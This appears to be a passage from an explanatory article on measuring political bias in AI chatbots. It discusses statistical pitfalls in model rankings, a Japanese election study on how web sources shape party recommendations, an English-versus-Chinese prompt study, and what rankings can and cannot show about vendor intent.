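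This formula doesn't account for every model having answered the same questions. A more suitable test uses only the questions on which two models differed. The evidence for a difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek would be strongest if they differed on only three questions and GPT-5.5 was the one-sided model on all three. Even then, if each model were equally likely to be the one-sided one, the same model would be one-sided on all three questions 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, even the pattern that gives the weakest evidence, 24 questions against 2, would occur by chance about once in 95,000 tries.

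A researcher would need nearly 300 different questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 80% and 70%, and asking the same 30 questions five times is not a substitute.

The number of questions also limits the Swedish study, which used 148,302 prompts but compared models with parties on only 97 issues. For each model there are 28 pairs of parties to compare, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two of these comparisons would look significant by chance. After Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for this, no difference remained significant. Grok's distances from the Social Democrats and from the Moderates, the main center-right party, differed by about 0.002 points on a four-point scale.

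More texts would not correct errors in the grading either. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, a study of English and Chinese prompts discussed below, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched human labels well in those languages. But Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking the model in Swedish. Hall warns that language models' judgments of slant often differ from those of Americans.

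### What a model can read

A chatbot that searches the web can change its advice when the available websites change, even if the vendor doesn't change the model. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, studied this during Japan's 2026 lower-house election. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of 11 parties a voter should support, using 36,300 invented voter profiles. The profiles varied in gender and place of residence, and most included a left-leaning or right-leaning position on one of 12 policies.

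Every model was more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party when the voter held left-leaning positions. If the voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance of a Communist recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, although other left-wing parties, such as Reiwa, held the same position. The voter's positions on economic policies, such as the consumption tax and social insurance, had smaller effects and spread the recommendations across more parties.

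Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models could read. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are fully open, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect text for AI companies. The models also often misidentified the party's newspaper as independent journalism. Party websites, mainly the Communist Party's, were the leading type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's responses.

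But the citations don't explain the differences between models. Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet it had the largest shifts toward the Communist Party. Comparing Grok with and without the ability to search posts on X gives cleaner evidence, because only the sources changed. When it could search X, its recommendations of the Communist Party fell by 1.0 percentage point and those of Reiwa rose by 1.9 points. These effects are real but much smaller than the effect of the voter's own position.

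When the profile included no policy position, the models showed no general left lean. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of cases. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in less than 5% of cases, which Miyazaki and Hall attribute to their high refusal rates of 55% and 66%. But refusals explain only part of the gap, because the Liberal Democratic Party's share of the answers that named a party was still only about 10% for GPT-5 Mini and 14% for Gemini.

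### Where a model comes from and which language it answers in

Comparisons between American and Chinese vendors can mix the effect of a model's origin with the effect of the test language. Lim and Röttger (2026) varied both in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They gave two American models (GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3) the same 36,000 writing requests about 60 political issues, half in English and half in Chinese.

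Researchers measured the effect of origin by comparing American and Chinese models' stances in the same language, and the effect of language by comparing English and Chinese answers from models of the same origin. Both comparisons used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same mix of stances and increases as the mixes become more different. Language had a slightly larger effect on average (0.0663, compared with 0.0559 for origin), but origin had a larger effect on most issues about the United States.

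On issues about China, the share of DeepSeek's texts that were entirely favorable rose from 11% in English to 30% in Chinese. Llama's rose from 7% to 17%, so the shift was not limited to Chinese models. The US-related issues on which Llama's stance changed most with the language included US protectionism and the effect of China's electric car boom on the United States. A ranking of vendors on trade policy could therefore differ between English and Chinese.

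A model's origin also combines several possible causes, including the training text, the company's choices and the laws the company has to follow. Two models per country are too few to separate these. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports on a further study that links models' views to the companies and countries that built them. Such a link could arise without anyone choosing the views.

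### What follows from a ranking

A well-run comparison can establish that two models behave differently under one stated protocol. In the Post's June 2026 test, which used 30-word answers and no added context, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides of these questions far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Applying that result to another language, longer answers or a consumer app would require testing it there.

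The model with the lowest score is not necessarily neutral. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory, and some people would see that as false balance. The test also did not require Gemini to choose between policies.

A ranking also cannot show that a vendor intended its model's political lean. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, connects Grok's texts to Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to be more in line with his own views. This link is plausible for migration and gender. But Americans rated Grok the most left-slanted model in 2025, when Musk was already campaigning against "woke" AI, so a model's politics can differ from its owner's wishes. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that their study measures users' perceptions,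 not companies' motives. Evidence of intent would have to come from a vendor's training instructions, internal documents or deliberate changes to a model.

Agreement between vendors is just as easy to overinterpret. Models from different companies gave the same answer to economic questions far more often than economists did, and the companies train them on much of the same text. In Japan, models from three companies recommended the same party to left-leaning voters, although other parties held the same positions. If five vendors' models all oppose tariffs, they may have learned the same sound economics or the same slant. Determining which requires checking their claims about prices and jobs against the research, rather than counting how many models agree.
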